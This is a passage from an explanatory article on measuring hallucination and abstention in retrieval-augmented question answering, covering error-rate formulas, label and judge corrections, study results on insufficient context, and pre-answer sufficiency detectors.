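Brehme and Jatowt got a more encouraging result for correctness. Their three models ranked in the same order on generated questions as on the original HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions. But the ranking did not hold for faithfulness, which measures how far the retrieved passages support an answer and is therefore more closely related to hallucination. On the original MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.771, GPT-5 nano 0.700 and Gemma 4 31B 0.571. On the generated questions, all three scored between 0.883 and 0.886.

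The search probably explains much of this, since it found 93% of the needed passages for the generated questions but only 54% for the original ones. A model that nearly always gets the passages it needs rarely has to go beyond them, so a test with easy questions can miss differences that appear when the search fails.

None of these comparisons covers abstention. Van Elburg and colleagues used only answerable questions, and Brehme and Jatowt had no human-written unanswerable questions to compare with their generated ones. A generated test may therefore rank models differently on abstention than real users' questions would.

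A developer can check this on a small scale before launch. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users. These don't need formal labelling if the aim is only to compare length and subject. Testing abstention takes more work, because someone who knows the documents has to decide which questions can't be answered from them and which only need clarification. If the proportions matched Warsaw's, about half the questions would need that decision.

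## What an abstention score says about hallucination in use

An operator who tests a system before launch usually wants to know how often it will give users unsupported answers. That depends on how the system handles both kinds of question and on how many of each kind users ask:

*H* = *u* × *f*(u) + (1 − *u*) × *f*(a)

*H* is the share of all questions that get an unsupported answer, and *u* is the share that the knowledge base cannot answer. The error rates are *f*(u) on unanswerable questions and *f*(a) on answerable ones. Probes estimate only *f*(u), which is roughly 100% minus the abstention rate, so the operator has to get *u* and *f*(a) from another source.

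### One system, two groups of users

The library's system abstained on 80 of 100 unanswerable questions, so its *f*(u) is 20%. It also refused 15% of the answerable ones. Suppose that another 3% of the answerable questions get an unsupported answer. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 questions if 5% or 49% are unanswerable. The 49% is the share of the Warsaw students' questions without a single static source. It is probably too high for *u*, since some of those only needed clarification.

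| Per 1,000 questions | *u* = 5% | *u* = 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers to unanswerable questions | 10 | 98 |
| Unsupported answers to answerable questions | 28.5 | 15.3 |
| All unsupported answers (*H*) | 38.5 (3.9%) | 113.3 (11.3%) |
| Unsupported share of the answers given | 4.7% | 21.3% |

When few questions are unanswerable, nearly three quarters of the unsupported answers come from answerable questions, which the probes never test. Halving *f*(u) would lower *H* from 3.9% to about 3.4%, while halving *f*(a) would lower it to 2.4%. The two kinds of question contribute equally to *H* when 13% of questions are unanswerable. Above that share, most unsupported answers come from unanswerable questions, which the probes do test.

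The last row is closer to what users experience, because a refusal cannot mislead them. At 49%, about one answer in five is unsupported, even though the system abstains on 80% of the probes in both columns.

*H* ignores refusals, so the over-refusal rate still has to stand beside it.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose 8% of the probes do have an answer in the knowledge base, the same as the share of requests that failed UAEval4RAG's human check of categories. If the system answers 95% of these mislabelled questions, the test counts every one of those answers as a failure. With *w* for the mislabelled share and *r* for the rate at which the system answers them:

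measured rate = (1 − *w*) × *f*(u) + *w* × *r* = 0.92 × 20% + 0.08 × 95% = 26%

Solving for *f*(u) gives the correction:

*f*(u) = (measured rate − *w* × *r*) ÷ (1 − *w*) = (26% − 7.6%) ÷ 0.92 = 20%

Wrong labels distort the results of good systems most. A true rate of 2% would be measured as 9.4%, and a system that never gave an unsupported answer would still score 7.6%. Comparisons between systems are less affected. If two systems answer the mislabelled questions equally often, the measured gap between them is only 8% smaller than the true gap.

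The correction depends on accurate estimates of *w* and *r*. If reviewers find 8 wrong labels in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 4% to 15%, which puts the corrected rate between 14% and 23%. *r* is harder to estimate because mislabelled questions are often those whose answers the verifier's search missed, and the tested system's search may miss them too. If the system answers only half of these questions, the measured rate is 22.4%, and a tester who assumes *r* is 95% will overcorrect to 16%.

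Judges make mistakes as well, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a 1978 formula from medical screening to correct for them. Applied to a test of abstention, it reads:

true share answered = (judged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real answers that the judge labels as answers, and specificity is the share of real abstentions it labels as abstentions. If both are 96%, a judged share of 26% becomes 23.9% after correcting for the judge's errors. Also correcting for the wrong labels lowers *f*(u) to 17.7%.

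The tester needs human-labelled responses to estimate these two rates, and needs many if the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 30% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones. If this judge passes 30% of all responses, the tester needs about 200 human-labelled examples to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, no matter how many test questions there are.

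### Wrong answers from sufficient evidence

Joren and colleagues report figures for both error rates on 115 deliberately hard questions. People judged the context sufficient for 63 of the questions and insufficient for 52. For each of five models, the table gives the percentage of questions in each group that the model answered wrongly or declined to answer, and the percentage it answered correctly when the context was insufficient.

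| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 1.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 61.5 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 11.1 | 36.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 73.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 3.2 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 9.6 |

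A test with only insufficient contexts would favour GPT-4o over Claude, with 15.4% wrong answers against 36.5%. But Claude was wrong less often when the context was sufficient, so it would give fewer wrong answers overall if less than about 31% of contexts were insufficient. Both models date from 2024, and on sufficient contexts Claude gave two wrong answers and GPT-4o gave eight, so the example is weak evidence about the models themselves. It does show that the ranking of two systems can depend on the mix of questions.

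Not every wrong answer in the left half of the table was unsupported. In some cases the researchers examined, the source contradicted the reference answer, so a model that followed the source got no credit. In others, the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or got the arithmetic wrong.

The table sorts questions by what the search returned, but *u* depends on what the knowledge base contains. If the search misses the right chunk for 9% of answerable questions, as in DeclineCraft, and the system gives unsupported answers in 20% of those cases, search failures alone add 1.8 percentage points to *f*(a). At the 45% miss rate of the best search in Warsaw, they would add 9 points. Probes can help estimate this part of *f*(a) if the tester also knows how often the search fails.

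For long answers, *f*(a) also depends on whether we count claims or whole answers. Khoeurn and colleagues split 20 answers from MARO, their system of five cooperating agents, into 195 factual claims. About 18% of the claims contradicted a retrieved source, appeared in none, or appeared only in one of the system's own drafts, and 14 of the 20 answers (70%) contained at least one such claim. The sample is not typical, because the researchers drew it from answers that were more complete than a simpler system's, and longer answers have more room for mistakes.

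Changing a system can also make it better at one kind of question and worse at the other. In the study by Xie and colleagues, where search lowered abstention, it also raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. If right answers and right abstentions count equally, search improved the overall score unless about two thirds or more of the questions were unanswerable. A tester who looked only at abstention would have concluded that search made the models worse.

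### Partial evidence

*f*(u) is an average over questions that lack different amounts of evidence. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that omit a fact with pages that give only the broad category it belongs to. With the category pages, abstention fell from 83.8% to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 75.0% to 43.3% for Granite, and from 45.0% to 18.1% for OLMo 2. In one case, OLMo 2 chose the right condition for the drug lovastatin without any page. Given a page that mentioned only "hyperlipidemia", the general term for high blood fats, it chose a related condition instead.

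The questions with category pages were harder to begin with, so it is fairer to compare each group's results with and without a page. Adding a silent page raised abstention by 28.5 points, while adding a category page raised it by only 14.7. Wrong answers made up slightly more than half of that difference, and correct answers made up the rest.

For the library, a category page might be a chunk that reads, "A limited number of unused days carry over." The chunk is on the right subject and confirms that a carry-over scheme exists, which makes it easy for the model to add a number. If a test's probes mostly concern subjects that the handbook never mentions, its *f*(u) will be too low for employees who ask how many days carry over.

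Some questions are only partly answerable. An employee might ask how many days of leave there are and how many carry over, when the documents give only one of those numbers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) deals with such questions, where a system should answer one part and abstain on another.

Insufficient passages also help models to reach correct answers. With insufficient context, Joren and colleagues found 35–62% correct answers on standard question sets and 8–23% on their 115 hard questions. In some cases, the passages supplied some of the linked facts needed for an answer and the model remembered or inferred the rest, or it guessed which meaning of an ambiguous question the writer intended. Some sufficiency labels were probably wrong too, since the model that assigned them had matched people's judgments on 93% of the hard questions. Every correct answer that really lacked support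 counts towards *H*.

Even so, irrelevant or incomplete passages can make a model answer wrongly much more often. Rashtchian and Juan, who co-wrote the study, report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025) that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder.

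In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models the same questions with different contexts. They asked each question repeatedly without documents to find out which answers a model knew. With no context, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it should have been able to answer and got 21.7% wrong. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5% of them and got 50.0% wrong. Replacing one of the ten with a supporting passage cut refusals to zero and wrong answers to 1.3%.

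Zhou and colleagues classify the 35.5% as over-refusal because the model knew the answers. Under the definition used for abstention tests, it is correct abstention because the context did not contain the answers. The wrong answers are failures under either definition, and they increased by almost as much as the refusals.

Training the model to say "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge raised its refusal rate on known questions to 67.8% when the passages were irrelevant. Training it on supporting passages and correct answers eliminated all refusals, including those on questions it did not know.

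Distractors seem to do much less harm when the answer is also present. When Setiawan replaced two of five supporting passages with distractors, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. The models in both studies are small, so larger ones may respond differently.

### Responses that decline and then answer

MARO's responses often don't fit the division into abstentions and answers used so far. When asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for its on-demand bus service, it replied that the material did not directly state the figure, then gave the city's general bus subsidies for 2019 and 2020.

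Khoeurn and colleagues gave MARO the same ten unanswerable questions in three separate runs. It hedged on nine, eight and seven of them, answered the rest, and never refused outright. Its average *f*(u) is 20% if hedges count as abstentions and 100% if they count as answers. With the illustrative 3% for answerable questions, *H* is therefore 3.9% or 7.9% when 5% of questions are unanswerable, and 11.3% or 50.5% when 49% are.

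Neither way of counting describes the bus reply well. The subsidy figures may be accurate and have a source, and the reply includes a statement that the requested figure is missing. But a policy researcher in a hurry could still copy the wrong number. The researchers argue that a figure from another year can mislead as much as a confident wrong answer.

The labelling rule classifies a reply as a hedge if it contains the standard refusal phrase and has at least 400 characters, even if it is just a careful explanation of what is missing. People checked the boundary between refusals and other responses, but not the one between hedges and answers.

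The plain baseline had the opposite problem of refusing too often. It refused all ten unanswerable questions in every run, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. For about half of the answerable questions it refused, the search had returned at least one passage with relevant evidence, so the strict instruction to refuse was probably part of the cause. With only ten unanswerable questions, a perfect result is compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 72%.

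### Checking answers one at a time

Even if the estimate of *H* were perfect, an employee who has just read that ten days carry over could not tell from it whether that is true. Probes give a rate before deployment, but they cannot show which answers are false. Identifying those answers takes a check that runs on each question in use and doesn't require knowing the right answer.

RINSE, the detector that Chen and colleagues propose, scores the question and the retrieved passages before the model writes anything. It combines three signals:

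- **Coverage:** The program splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match for each piece in the passages. A poor match suggests that the passages leave out part of what the question asks.
- **A possible answer:** A small reading model looks for a phrase in any passage that fits the question better than "no answer" does.
- **The passages together:** A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question with the five most relevant passages. The program then measures how closely the model's hidden state resembles those for sufficient evidence.

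The program adjusts each signal for the number of passages, puts all three on the same scale and adds them with equal weights. A low total is a reason to search again or abstain. The calculation takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

Across the six question sets that the researchers had checked for cues, RINSE had an average pairwise accuracy of 0.837, compared with 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna when they asked it whether the evidence was sufficient. Luna's yes-or-no replies tied on 26–57% of pairs, depending on the set, while RINSE got full credit for even a tiny difference in the right direction. A graded score from Luna might have narrowed or closed the gap. On pairs from real searches, the two scores were nearly equal, with RINSE at 0.813 and Luna at 0.800.

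RINSE scored lowest on SQuAD 2.0, at 0.684, compared with 0.799 for Luna. The unanswerable questions in that set are near-misses, like the library's question about carrying over leave. RINSE scored highest on the fresh Wikipedia questions, at 0.973, but simple word coverage scored 0.939 on those. An operator whose users ask near-miss questions should therefore expect RINSE to perform worse than its average.

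A live check also needs a cut-off, and any cut-off blocks some good answers. Chen and colleagues placed RINSE in front of their 12 models and let a model answer only if the RINSE score was high enough. The share of cases the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. If those rates held in use and 5% of contexts were insufficient, the check would prevent about 6 unsupported answers per 1,000 questions and block 74 answers that had enough evidence. If 49% were insufficient, it would prevent 61 and block 40. Whether the check is worth running therefore depends, like *H*, on the unknown share of contexts that are insufficient.

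Because RINSE does not read the answer, it cannot catch a model that misreads a sufficient passage. The SURE-RAG detector by Qiu and colleagues reads the question, passages and answer together. It labels the evidence as supporting the answer, refuting it or being insufficient, and the system shows the answer only if the label is "supporting". This covers more kinds of error, but the check cannot run until the model has written the answer.

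Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from a sufficiency label and the language model's estimate of its own confidence. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. For some models and question sets, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the sufficiency label made no difference.

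MARO has a similar option, which replaces an answer with a refusal when a verifier finds support for less than half of the answer's claims. With this option and a wider search, MARO cleanly refused eight of the ten unanswerable questions in each run, up from none. It also refused six to eight of the 90 answerable questions, fewer than half as many as the plain baseline did.
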